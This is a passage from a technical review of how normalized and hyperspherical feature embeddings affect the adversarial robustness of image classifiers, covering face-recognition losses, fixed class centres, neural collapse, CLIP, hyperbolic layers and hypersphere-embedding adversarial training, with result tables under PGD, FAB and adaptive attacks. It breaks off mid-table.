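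Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) point out in *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature z is always perpendicular to z, because changing the length of z leaves the loss unchanged. To first order, an attacker can therefore increase the loss only by changing the direction of z.

Normalizing the features of a finished network does not make it more robust. If the class vectors have equal lengths and there are no biases, dividing z by its length changes no label, so the network keeps exactly the same adversarial examples. Without normalization, a network can widen its margins tenfold by multiplying all its features by ten, but L also grows tenfold, so the safe distance between inputs stays the same. Normalization prevents the network from widening its margins this way. Any gain in robustness must come from how the normalized loss affects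 training.

### Face-recognition networks under attack

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked networks trained with the SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace losses. An attacker can try to push the features of two photographs of the same person beyond the system's threshold angle (dodging) or bring those of two different people within it (impersonation).

Yang and colleagues' tests included five IResNet50 networks trained with different losses. For each pair of photographs, they searched for the smallest successful change. The table gives the medians in steps of brightness, out of 255. The l2 columns give the root mean square change per coordinate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches directly for the smallest successful l2 change. The l∞ columns give the largest change in any coordinate under BIM.

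| Training loss | LFW accuracy | Dodging, l2 | Impersonation, l2 | Dodging, l∞ | Impersonation, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Additive margin softmax | 99.2% | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Changes of less than two brightness steps were enough to fool every network. CosFace resisted dodging slightly better than the other losses, and ordinary softmax resisted impersonation best. Additive margin softmax and CosFace subtract the margin from the cosine in the same way, so the difference in their results must come from something other than the formula. For dodging in l2, their results differ by 0.11, and the range across all five losses is only 0.15.

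The thresholds account for some of the pattern. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the LFW pairs for each network. As angles, these are 70 degrees for softmax, 74 for ArcFace and 77 for CosFace. With a wider threshold, a dodging attack has to turn the feature further and an impersonation attack less far. Across these three networks, dodging becomes harder and impersonation easier as the threshold widens. SphereFace and additive margin softmax, with thresholds of 69 and 63 degrees, don't fit this explanation.

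Yang and colleagues concluded that features that separate people better do not make a network substantially more robust, and that architecture matters more than the loss. Among networks trained with the CosFace loss, the median l∞ change needed for impersonation was 0.77 steps for a ShuffleNet with 1.5 million parameters and 1.05 steps for a ResNet-50 with 40 million. Adversarial training raised the median much further, to about ten steps, but lowered LFW accuracy to 91%.

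### Class centres fixed in advance

Face-recognition losses leave the class vectors free to move during training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed them beforehand. Their Max-Mahalanobis centres μ_l all have the same length, 10 in the experiments, and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For ten classes, this is the equally spaced arrangement described above. The network then learns to put each image's features on the centre of its class by minimizing

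½ ‖z − μ_y‖².

This loss uses squared distance instead of a softmax, so every feature whose loss is at most C lies within √(2C) of its centre. In a 64-dimensional feature space, halving C shrinks the volume of the ball of that radius by a factor of 2³², or about four billion. With ordinary softmax training, the loss can keep falling as a feature already on the correct side moves farther out, so features spread over a large region.

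Pang and colleagues expected this density to help because robust learning can require far more samples than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues had shown for a simple model. They reasoned that if new photographs are hard to get, packing the features of the existing ones together might supply enough samples locally. But the photographs themselves stay as far apart as before, and packing their features together does not directly limit the features of the altered images between them.

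The first tests looked promising. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255. PGD attacks can be untargeted, where any error counts as a success, or targeted, where the network must predict a chosen wrong class. For the networks trained with the squared distance, they changed the attack's objective to match the new loss.

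| Class centres and loss | Unchanged images | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, softmax | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| Equally spaced, softmax | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| Random, squared distance | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Equally spaced, squared distance | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

Most of the apparent gain came from the squared distance. Random centres on the sphere already gave 18.4%, and equal spacing added about six points. Equal spacing with an ordinary softmax gave almost no protection against the targeted attack.

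Several of the other measurements suggest that PGD was missing adversarial examples. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network with an average l2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for ordinary training. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.17 is less than one brightness step per coordinate. PGD could change every coordinate by eight steps, yet it left a quarter of the images correctly labelled. PGD probably failed on images that do have adversarial examples within its budget, although both results could be accurate if the Carlini–Wagner changes were concentrated in a few coordinates.

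An attack that estimates gradients by querying the network also grew stronger with more queries. The network correctly labelled 57% of images when the attack used a batch of 128 queries, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. These figures were approaching the PGD results, and Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network wasn't hiding its gradients. But accuracy was still falling at the largest batch, so the test doesn't show how low it would have gone with more queries.

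The untargeted objective also has a geometric flaw, because it pushes the feature away from its own centre in any direction. Moving a feature from its centre at length 10 straight out to length 20 raises the loss from 0 to 50 without changing the label. The nearest point on a boundary is only 7.45 from the centre, and the loss there is 28. An attack can therefore raise the loss substantially without getting closer to an error. The targeted version avoids this problem, but an attacker who aims at a single class may miss an easier error in one of the other eight.

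*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends attack objectives for which a higher value always means the attack is more likely to succeed. When no single objective does this well, it recommends targeting each wrong class in turn. The paper re-examined thirteen published defences, including Max-Mahalanobis training, and circumvented all of them with attacks designed for each one. Nearly all of the original evaluations, including Pang and colleagues', had already used some form of adaptive attack. The 24.8% is therefore an upper bound from an attack that was too weak, and isn't evidence that fixed centres protect a network.

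Another of the paper's attacks targeted a detector that looked for unusual logits. The attacker picked an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to bring the attacked image's logits as close as possible to those of the chosen image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier every time, and a version of the detector that used a single source of noise caught only 17% of the attacks. If an attacker can move an image's logits most of the way to those of a real image from another class, a somewhat wider gap between the classes will not stop the attack.

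### Equal spacing without being told to

Ordinary training often produces the ideal arrangement. If training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means become equally far from their common average and from one another. Each class vector comes to point in the direction from that average to its class mean, and the network comes to predict the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse in 2020 and expected it to make networks more robust.

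Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested that expectation in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, for 400 passes through CIFAR-10, until the collapse was clear. They then attacked the training images, whose features were almost exactly on their class means. Ten-step PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 left the arrangement of the features nearly intact.

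When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by the label the network now gave them, the average direction of each group was close to the original mean of that wrong class. They call this "cluster leaping", because the features moved to other classes instead of scattering over the space between them. In a more controlled test, they altered every image of one class to make the network label it as the next class on the list. All the attacks succeeded, and the means of the attacked features were again equally spaced, although they had different lengths and the features varied more around them.

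An attack could move an input's features all the way from one class mean to another even if the network shrinks distances. With the features scaled to length one, two of ten equally spaced means are 1.49 apart, and the budget allows an l2 change of 1.74 in the input. A network that shrinks distances to 0.86 of their original size could therefore permit the move. That factor is twice the limit of 0.43 derived above.

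Early layers seem to amplify adversarial perturbations less than late ones. Su and colleagues built a nearest-mean classifier from each layer's features and tested it on adversarial examples made against the full network. The early-layer classifiers still labelled about 40% of them correctly. This suggests that much of the damage builds up as the input passes through the network, but the figure is not a robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the final output.

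On test images the collapse is incomplete even without an attack, so their margins are narrower on average than those of training images. Equal spacing doesn't appear to be necessary for robustness. Su and colleagues trained robust networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on original and altered images, and these networks did not develop equally spaced class means.

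### Normalized embeddings in CLIP

CLIP, which compares images with captions, is an example of normalization in a model trained on far more varied data. According to *AGC* (2026), CLIP scales image and caption features to length one, so only the angle between them affects the label.

CLIP is nevertheless very easy to fool. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports tests with ten steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The accuracy of CLIP B/32 fell from 76.7% to 4.0% on general image datasets and from 71.8% to 0.3% on fine-grained ones. The larger L/14 model was more accurate on unchanged images, at 83.7% and 84.2%, but fell to the same 4.0% and 0.3% under attack.

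CLIP is a weak test of equal spacing, because its features are far from equally spaced. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) collects earlier findings that CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the sphere and covers the sphere very unevenly. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same unevenness in other CLIP-like models and found it stronger than in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

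The effect on the margin can be large. If an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.25 with the closest wrong one, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the formula above gives a feature margin of 0.05/√0.4, or 0.079. That is about a tenth of the best margin for ten classes, so the network's L would have to be about ten times smaller to give the same protection. CLIP therefore shows that normalization is not enough to resist attack, while neural collapse is the stronger evidence that wide spacing isn't enough either.

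The geometry may be more useful for detecting attacks than for preventing them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that clean features concentrate in a few directions, so an attack tends to push a feature out of the region they occupy. One of their scores is the average distance from an image's feature to its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean features, and a large distance marks the image as suspect. This is compatible with the leaps that Su and colleagues saw, because an attacked feature can point close to the mean of another class and still be farther from that class's features than those features are from one another.

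*AGC* instead moves an attacked feature along the sphere towards an estimate of where it should have been. The network remains as sensitive as before, so the defence depends on that estimate being right even when an attacker chooses images that account for this correction.

### Hyperbolic features

If the shape of the feature space mattered much by itself, replacing the sphere with a very different space should change how well networks resist attack. Hyperbolic space is a natural candidate. In the Poincaré ball, one way of representing it, every feature is a point a inside a ball of radius one, and the distance between two points is

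arcosh( 1 + 2‖a − b‖² / ((1 − ‖a‖²)(1 − ‖b‖²)) ).

Distance from the centre grows without limit towards the edge. A point at radius 0.9 is 2.9 from the centre, and one at 0.99 is 5.3. The ample room near the edge suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out. Unlike on the sphere, a feature's distance from the centre carries information.

In *Angular Gradient Sign Method*, Jo, Yang and Kim (2026) tested whether attackers make use of that extra coordinate. An FGSM attack at 8/255 reduced a hyperbolic network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.44% to 19.67%. They then split each shift of the features into a radial part, towards or away from the centre, and an angular part. Applying only the radial part left accuracy at 53.44%, while applying only the angular part reduced it to 25.56%. An attack designed to increase the angular part reduced accuracy to 13.93%.

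A feature vector has one radial direction and many angular ones, so the radial part of a shift may do little harm partly because it is short. Even so, the result fits the derivation for the sphere. Normalization removes a direction that was already of little use to the attacker.

Stronger attacks removed most of these networks' accuracy. Jo and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.21% to 8.05% under PGD at 8/255. They also attacked HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model for images and captions. Given a caption from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, its smaller version ranked the right image in the top five 55.1% of the time before the attack and 3.0% of the time after PGD at 3.2/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also arranges classes in a Poincaré ball, but fine-tunes the model on PGD examples instead of relying on the space for protection.

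Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero made the most direct comparison of geometries by giving the same small vision transformer four different final layers. One was an ordinary linear layer. The other three measured the distance from a feature to a learned point for each class, one in flat space, one on a sphere and one in a Poincaré ball. They trained each version five times on 50 images per class from three medical collections. Then they attacked only images that all four versions had labelled correctly, using an l∞ budget of 4/255, 20 steps, three random starts and two losses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

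| Final layer | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96.88% | 98.33% | 99.32% |
| Flat distance | 96.41% | 97.71% | 98.13% |
| Spherical | 94.84% | 98.33% | 98.72% |
| Hyperbolic | 93.59% | 96.25% | 89.35% |

Only the hyperbolic layer on the organ images has a large advantage over the rest, and Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero traced it to a numerical limit in the software, which keeps features just inside the edge of the ball. Between 40% and 47% of the features from clean images had reached that limit, where changing the length of the raw feature vector had almost no effect. The hyperbolic version was also the least accurate on clean images in all three collections.

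They then retrained it with the curvature reduced from 1 to 0.1, which makes the ball larger and flatter. Features no longer reached the limit, and recognition of unchanged images improved in all 15 matched runs. On the organ images, the attack's success rate rose from 89.70% to 99.27%. On the sphere, the same change only alters the radius, which the learned scale can compensate for, and the success rate moved by at most 1.5 points. Since the networks at the two curvatures were trained separately, the comparison doesn't prove that the limit alone caused the difference.

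The last control on the blood-cell images kept the network trained with the linear layer frozen and fitted only new final layers to its features. A ten-step PGD attack then succeeded 98.0% of the time against the linear layer, 97.5% against the hyperbolic one, 96.9% against the spherical one and 95.0% against the one using flat distance. Some of the five runs left at most a few dozen images to attack, so this ranking is unreliable. The networks were also very small and trained on little data, and success rates this close to 100% left little room for differences between the geometries.

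## How hypersphere embedding changes adversarial training

Normalizing features and class vectors gives little protection to a network trained only on ordinary images. Pang and colleagues add this normalization to adversarial training. They argue that it makes the attack that produces the training images more efficient and shifts the update that follows towards hard examples.

### The training loop

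Their version of hypersphere embedding combines feature normalization, weight normalization and the CosFace margin m. On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network called WRN-34-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, a scale s of 15 and a margin of 0.2. For each batch, training with PGD works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around each image x.
2. Compute the feature vector z. Divide z and every class vector by their own lengths, and take the cosines between them as the logits, with no biases.
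3. Compute the cross-entropy and its gradient with respect to the image.
4. Move every coordinate by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then project the image back within the budget. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. On the final image x\*, subtract m from the cosine for the correct class, multiply all the cosines by s and compute the cross-entropy again.
6. Update the hidden layers and the class vectors to lower this loss.

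The loss in step 5 is

−log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j) ) ],

where the sum covers all the wrong classes j. In the final version of the paper, the attack uses the cosines without the scale, although an earlier version multiplied them by s there too. The normalization adds almost nothing to the training time. On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues lowered the scale to 10 and kept the margin at 0.2.

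The same change fits other forms of adversarial training. PGD-AT, the method of Mądry and colleagues, trains only on attacked images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains on original and attacked images and penalizes differences between their logits. TRADES trains on original images and penalizes differences between the predictions on original and attacked ones. With hypersphere embedding, they become:

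| Method | What the attack increases | What training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | Margin loss on the attacked image |
| ALP | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | Margin loss on both images, plus the difference between their cosines |
| TRADES | Difference between the two predictions | Margin loss on the original image, plus the difference between the two predictions |

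TRADES therefore applies the margin only to original images, while PGD-AT applies it only to attacked ones.

### What the attack's gradient contains

The argument about the attack begins with a lemma that extends the linear case to any loss L for small changes to the input. The strongest l2 change of length ε follows the gradient and raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₂. The strongest l∞ change of size ε follows the gradient's signs, as FGSM does, and raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁.

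A second lemma breaks the gradient down by class. Let h_l be the logit of class l and f_l its probability. The cross-entropy for an image of class y is

L = −h_y + log Σ e^(h_l).

The gradient of the logarithm is Σ f_l ∇h_l. Since the probabilities add up to one,

∇L = −Σ f_l ∇(h_y − h_l),

where the sum now covers only the wrong classes. Each wrong class contributes the gradient of its gap with the correct class, weighted by its current probability.

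Pang and colleagues then assume that one wrong class y\*, the label the image ends up with, is far more probable than all the other wrong classes. Only its term matters, so the attack lowers the gap

h_y − h_y\* = ‖W_y − W_y\*‖ ‖z‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the feature vector z and the difference W_y − W_y\*. The boundary between the two classes is at φ = 90°, where the gap is zero. By the product rule,

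∇(‖z‖ cos φ) = cos φ ∇‖z‖ + ‖z‖ ∇cos φ.

The term containing ∇‖z‖ changes only the length of the feature vector. Without biases, changing that length never changes the label, so any part of the step that does this is wasted. Feature normalization removes the term and leaves only ∇cos φ.

For example, suppose ‖z‖ is 10, cos φ is 0.8, and their gradients with respect to the image are perpendicular, with lengths 20 and 2. The length part of the combined gradient is then 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the angle part is 10 × 2 = 20. An l2 step of 0.1 along the combined gradient lowers cos φ by 0.156, while the same step along the gradient of cos φ alone lowers it by 0.2.

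The first lemma shows that a small step along the gradient of cos φ lowers cos φ at least as much as any other step of the same size. The advantage of normalization is greatest far from the boundary. At the boundary, cos φ is zero, so the length part of the gradient disappears even without normalization.

However, the lemma covers only one step, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper objected that it may not represent PGD with many steps. Choosing the best direction at each step doesn't guarantee the shortest route overall. In the paper's drawing of the two routes, the attack without normalization crosses the boundary after a smaller total change, but in more steps.

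### Testing the attack on an ordinary network

Another referee pointed out that the submitted paper contained no direct evidence that normalization makes attacks more effective. Networks trained with hypersphere embedding might be more robust for a different reason, such as more tightly clustered features. For the final version, Pang and colleagues tested the effect of normalization on attacks more directly. They attacked a WRN-34-10 that they had trained in the ordinary way, without normalization, both with and without feature normalization in the attack's loss.

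| Attack | Accuracy without normalization in the attack | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one step | 67.09% | 62.89% |
| PGD, two steps | 50.37% | 33.75% |

Normalization made the attack stronger, especially with two steps. Every case uses the same network, so differences in what it learned can't explain the results.

The test doesn't show that removing the length part was the cause. Dividing z by its length also makes the logits much smaller, which changes the probabilities f_l and therefore the weight of each wrong class in the gradient. Smaller logits can also keep the gradient from rounding to zero, a problem Croce and Hein solved by dividing the logits by a constant. Dividing by a constant leaves the length part in place, so running the same two attacks with that change instead would separate the effect of smaller logits from the effect of removing the length part.

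Pang and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps during training from one to seven, then tested each network with 20-step PGD. According to the values marked on their chart, three steps with hypersphere embedding gave higher accuracy under this attack (53.22%) than seven steps without it (52.67%). Each attack step needs one gradient computation and the update needs another, so three-step training needs four computations per batch, compared with eight for seven-step training.

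This is useful for training but weaker evidence about the mechanism. The networks differ in their attacks, class vectors, margins and updates, and any of these could account for half a percentage point.

### When several wrong classes matter

The reduction to one wrong class depends on the scale. Without a scale, no class can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. Suppose the closest of nine wrong classes has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature and the other eight have cosines of 0. At a scale of 15, the closest class accounts for 99.9% of the wrong classes' total weight. In the published attack, which uses unscaled cosines, it accounts for only 19%.

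With more classes, the approximation can fail even with a scale. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured angles between features and class vectors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The angle averaged 66.8 degrees for the correct class and 90.0 degrees for wrong classes, with a standard deviation of 3.0 degrees for the wrong classes. If the wrong-class angles follow a normal distribution, the closest of the 999 wrong classes is at about 80 degrees. In a normalized network with the same angles and a scale of 10, that class would account for about 0.5% of the wrong classes' total weight.

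Those angles come from unaltered images. An attack raises one wrong class's cosine as it proceeds, but that cosine would have to reach about 0.7 before the class accounted for half the weight. The correct class's cosine starts at only 0.39, so the predicted label could change well before then. The approximation would therefore be poor for most of the attack.

For TRADES, the derivation also assumes that the network gives the correct class a probability near 1 on the original image, which adversarially trained networks often don't. The approximation is worst at the start of the attack. When the attacked image equals the original, the difference between their predictions is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, but the approximation gives a nonzero gradient. Because the true gradient is zero there, TRADES has to start the attack from a slightly altered image.

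With normalized features, every logit depends only on the direction of z, so even the full sum over wrong classes contains no ∇‖z‖ term, and no part of the gradient is wasted on changing the feature's length. But the derivation no longer shows that each step moves directly towards one boundary. If many wrong classes have similar weights, the attack turns the feature away from the correct class and towards a mixture of the others, which may not be the quickest way to an error.

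### How normalization changes the update

The same product rule applies when training adjusts the parameters ω of the hidden layers. Without feature normalization, an image changes them in the direction

Σ f_l ‖W_y − W_l‖ ( cos φ_l ∇‖z‖ + ‖z‖ ∇cos φ_l ),

where the gradients are now with respect to ω, the sum covers the wrong classes, and φ_l is the angle between z and W_y − W_l. For an image that the network already classifies correctly, every cos φ_l is positive, so the update lengthens its feature vector. Pang and colleagues argue that training wastes effort on lengthening the features of easy examples and neglects the angles of hard ones, which in adversarial training are usually the attacked images.

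With feature normalization, the length is fixed at s and the direction of the update becomes

s Σ f_l ‖W_y − W_l‖ ∇cos φ_l.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so an easy example contributes less to training once its feature is well aligned, and hard examples can gradually dominate. Pang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to harder ones.

The formulas show only that normalization prevents the model from lowering its loss by lengthening features. Whether easy examples would dominate without normalization also depends on the probabilities f_l, which shrink as an image becomes easier. With one wrong class and a logit gap of 5, the wrong class has a probability of 0.67%. Doubling the feature's length raises the gap to 10 and lowers that probability to 0.0045%. The factor ‖z‖ in the angle part doubles, but its product with the probability falls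 by a factor of about 74. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore also reduces the influence of easy examples, but it can do so by lengthening their features.

When there are many classes, each cos φ_l can still have a steep slope even if the feature is well aligned with its class vector. If the feature lies exactly on its class vector and ten class vectors are equally spaced, φ_l is 42 degrees for every wrong class, and the slope of the cosine is still two thirds of its maximum. The contribution becomes small because the wrong classes have tiny probabilities and their nine gradients cancel, which an argument based on a single wrong class leaves out.

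Pang and colleagues trained networks with PGD-AT for 70 passes through CIFAR-10. For different layers, they then divided the size of the loss gradient for an attacked image by its size for the original image. The ratio was higher with hypersphere embedding, which they take as confirmation that it gives adversarial examples more influence on training.

PGD-AT trains only on attacked images, though, so the unaltered images in this ratio don't contribute to the update. The ratio is more relevant to ALP and TRADES, which train on both kinds of image. Comparing badly misclassified attacked images with those near the boundary would have tested the claim about hard examples more directly.

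### Whether hard examples deserve more weight

One referee asked Pang and colleagues why favouring hard examples should always help, since even people struggle to recognize some training images. Later work gives this doubt some support. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained ResNet18 networks on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images from CIFAR-10's training set. During PGD adversarial training, test accuracy didn't decline with the easiest images but did with random ones. With the hardest images, training failed and the network overfitted more severely.

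The study still concludes that hard images can help if training uses them adaptively. Normalization changes their weight gradually and keeps the easy images in the training set, so it is much milder than training on hard images alone.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a similar warning based on a simplified linear model. The more hard examples the adversarial training set contains, the less accurate the classifier is on unaltered normal examples. In both studies, hardness is a property of the original image. Pang and colleagues focus mainly on hardness that the attack creates, which may affect even a clear photograph. Their method doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so it may also give more weight to ambiguous photographs.

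### Class vectors that attacks push around

Weight normalization addresses a different imbalance, in the lengths of the class vectors. In an update without normalization, each image of class l adds (1 − f_l)z to the class vector W_l, and each image of another class subtracts f_l z from it, where z is the image's feature vector and f_l is the predicted probability of class l. This explains why Liu and colleagues found longer vectors for classes with more images. Longer features also lengthen a class's vector. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so any imbalance there has to come from the features or the attack. An attack that accepts any wrong label tends to choose a similar class, so it usually makes the classifier mistake a dog for a cat rather than an aeroplane.

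Suppose that the dog and cat vectors have length one and are perpendicular, and that the attack has moved a dog's feature onto the cat vector, so the network is almost certain the image shows a cat. An update of size 0.1 adds 0.1 times the cat vector to the dog vector and subtracts the same amount from the cat vector. The cat vector shrinks to length 0.9, and the dog vector turns about 6 degrees towards it. Attacked cats in later batches have the opposite effect. Pang and colleagues describe the result as an oscillation in the lengths and directions of the class vectors.

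Weight normalization removes the changes in length but not the oscillation in direction. In the example, the cat vector stays the same, but the dog vector still turns by 6 degrees. Pang and colleagues derive the update rule but don't measure the oscillation. Weight normalization alone left robust accuracy under PGD almost unchanged.

### What the margin adds

As in face recognition, the margin lets images that the network already classifies correctly keep influencing training. With the CIFAR-10 settings, an image whose correct class has a cosine of 0.7 and whose only competing class has 0.3 contributes about 19 times as much to the update as it would without a margin.

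Pang and colleagues don't derive a robustness benefit from this. They rely on earlier work that linked large margins to robustness, and on their own experiments.

Leaving the margin m out of a cross-entropy attack does not change the gradient's direction, because subtracting m from the correct class's cosine multiplies the probabilities of all the wrong classes by the same factor. This changes the gradient's length, which does not affect PGD because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. The scale does affect the direction, because it changes how the gradient weights the different wrong classes.

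### Angles in place of cosines

The cosine also has a drawback for the hardest examples. Its gradient is

∇cos φ = −sin φ ∇φ,

and the sine is largest at 90 degrees, on the boundary. An attacked image that has barely crossed the boundary therefore gets the full weight, while one at 150 degrees gets only half. Most adversarial training uses each attacked image for a single update, so a badly misclassified image may never get the chance to dominate. Pang and colleagues therefore propose a modified version, m-HE, which replaces each logit cos θ_l with −θ_l. The slope with respect to each angle is then constant.

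For ten equally spaced classes, less needs correcting than this suggests. As a feature moves along the shortest path from its own class vector to another, φ increases from 42 to 138 degrees. Its sine rises from 0.67 to 1 at the boundary, then falls back to 0.67. Even a feature that has reached the wrong class vector therefore keeps two thirds of the maximum weight.

The sine is also the same at 42 degrees as at 138, so using angles raises the relative weight of well-placed features as much as badly misplaced ones. A referee of Pang and colleagues' paper thought this conflicted with its main argument, which relies on the bounded cosine to reduce the influence of easy examples. The probabilities f_l still reduce that influence, but they would do so without a cosine.

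The modified version, m-HE, did slightly better than the cosine version when training used only attacked images. With PGD-AT, accuracy rose from 59.36% to 59.90% under 20-step PGD and from 57.59% to 58.46% under 500-step PGD, but fell from 61.56% to 59.47% under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary. Pang and colleagues report that m-HE also did better with FreeAT and FastAT, two faster methods that train only on attacked images. With TRADES, it did slightly worse under PGD. With ALP, it did worse under 20-step PGD but better under 500-step PGD.

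The modified version used a margin of 0.1, while the standard one used 0.2. Subtracting a margin from a cosine also has a different effect from subtracting it from an angle, so removing the sine may not be the only cause of these small differences.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) argue that existing forms of adversarial training don't make full use of the angles. They add a penalty to the cosine loss equal to the squared angle between the attacked feature and its correct class vector. The penalty's slope is proportional to the angle, so it is three times as steep at 90 degrees as at 30. Unlike the sine, the slope keeps increasing beyond 90 degrees.

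Fakorede and colleagues set the margin to zero and used two penalties instead. The first is on the squared angle. The second lowers the largest cosine between each class vector and any other, which spreads the class vectors over the sphere. The first penalty improved accuracy under attacks stronger than PGD but slightly reduced it under PGD, while the second mainly helped against PGD.

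## Measured robustness of hypersphere embedding under stronger attacks

In 2020, hypersphere embedding appeared to add more than five points to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, as measured with 20-step PGD. Under stronger attacks, the gain shrinks to about one point or disappears.

### The 2020 results by attack

Pang and colleagues trained six WRN-34-10 networks, using PGD-AT, ALP and TRADES, each with and without hypersphere embedding (HE in the tables). They attacked each network with an l∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. PGD-20 and PGD-500 take 20 and 500 steps. The feature attack targets the feature vector instead of the class probabilities. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

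| Attack | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with HE | ALP | ALP with HE | TRADES | TRADES with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75% | 86.19% | 87.18% | 89.91% | 84.62% | 84.88% |
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% | 52.29% | 57.69% | 56.48% | 62.02% |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% | 50.13% | 51.78% | 54.84% | 60.75% |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 49.55% | 48.64% | 55.09% | 58.13% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 50.54% | 51.86% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

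With PGD-AT, the gain from hypersphere embedding is 5.4 points under PGD-20, 3.2 under FAB and 0.5 under the feature attack. With TRADES, it is 5.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under the feature attack, but there is no gain under FAB. With ALP, the gain falls from 5.4 points to 1.7 when PGD takes 500 steps instead of 20, and there is a small loss under the feature attack.

An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the lowest accuracy in each column matters most. By that measure, hypersphere embedding raises PGD-AT by 1.7 points, lowers ALP by 0.9 and leaves TRADES almost unchanged. A NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper made the same comparison on the submitted version and called the improvement marginal. Another reviewer asked for accuracy against all the attacks combined, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The published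 results don't include that figure.

The Carlini–Wagner attack left accuracy at 84.00% without hypersphere embedding and 84.07% with it. Both are within three percentage points of the accuracy on unchanged images, so the attack had little effect. When Fakorede and colleagues optimized the same kind of loss with 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 54.79% for PGD-AT and 55.12% with hypersphere embedding.

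The most informative test in the 2020 paper is an adaptive attack. Standard PGD maximizes the cross-entropy of the network's output. Pang and colleagues also ran PGD on their training loss, which includes the scale s = 15 and the margin m = 0.2.

| Network and loss that PGD maximizes | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, cross-entropy of the output | 53.97% | 51.63% |
| PGD-AT with HE, cross-entropy of the output | 59.36% | 57.59% |
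| PGD-AT with HE, training loss | 55.25% | 52.54% |

Changing the loss reduces the gain from 5.4 points to 1.3 at 20 steps and from 6.0 to 0.9 at 500. FAB's 54.45% was too high for this network, since the adaptive attack found errors on about 2% more of the images. The margin doesn't change the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, so the scale must account for almost all of the difference between the two losses.

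### How a missing scale weakens PGD

In the 2020 paper's formulas, the standard attack uses cosines without the scale, so its logits are very small. Take ten equally spaced class vectors and a feature exactly on the correct one. Its cosine is 1 with its own class and −1/9 with each of the others, so the output gives the correct class a probability of

e / (e + 9e^(−1/9)) = 0.25.

With the cosines multiplied by 15, the same feature gets a probability of 0.9999995.

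Real features are less extreme, but the distortion remains. If the correct class's cosine exceeds each of the other nine by 0.29, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 90% at a scale of 15. Without the scale, the probability is 13%, barely above the 10% of a random guess.

This changes the direction of the attack's gradient, because the nine wrong classes get nearly equal weights. In the limit where all nine weights are equal, the attack lowers the difference between cos θ_y and the average of the other cosines. Equally spaced class vectors add up to zero, so the ten cosines do too, and this difference is (10/9)·cos θ_y. The attack then turns the feature away from its own class vector without steering it towards any other class.

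This can favour a correctly labelled image over an adversarial example. The table compares two altered versions of the same photograph, with cosines chosen for illustration.

| | First version | Second version |
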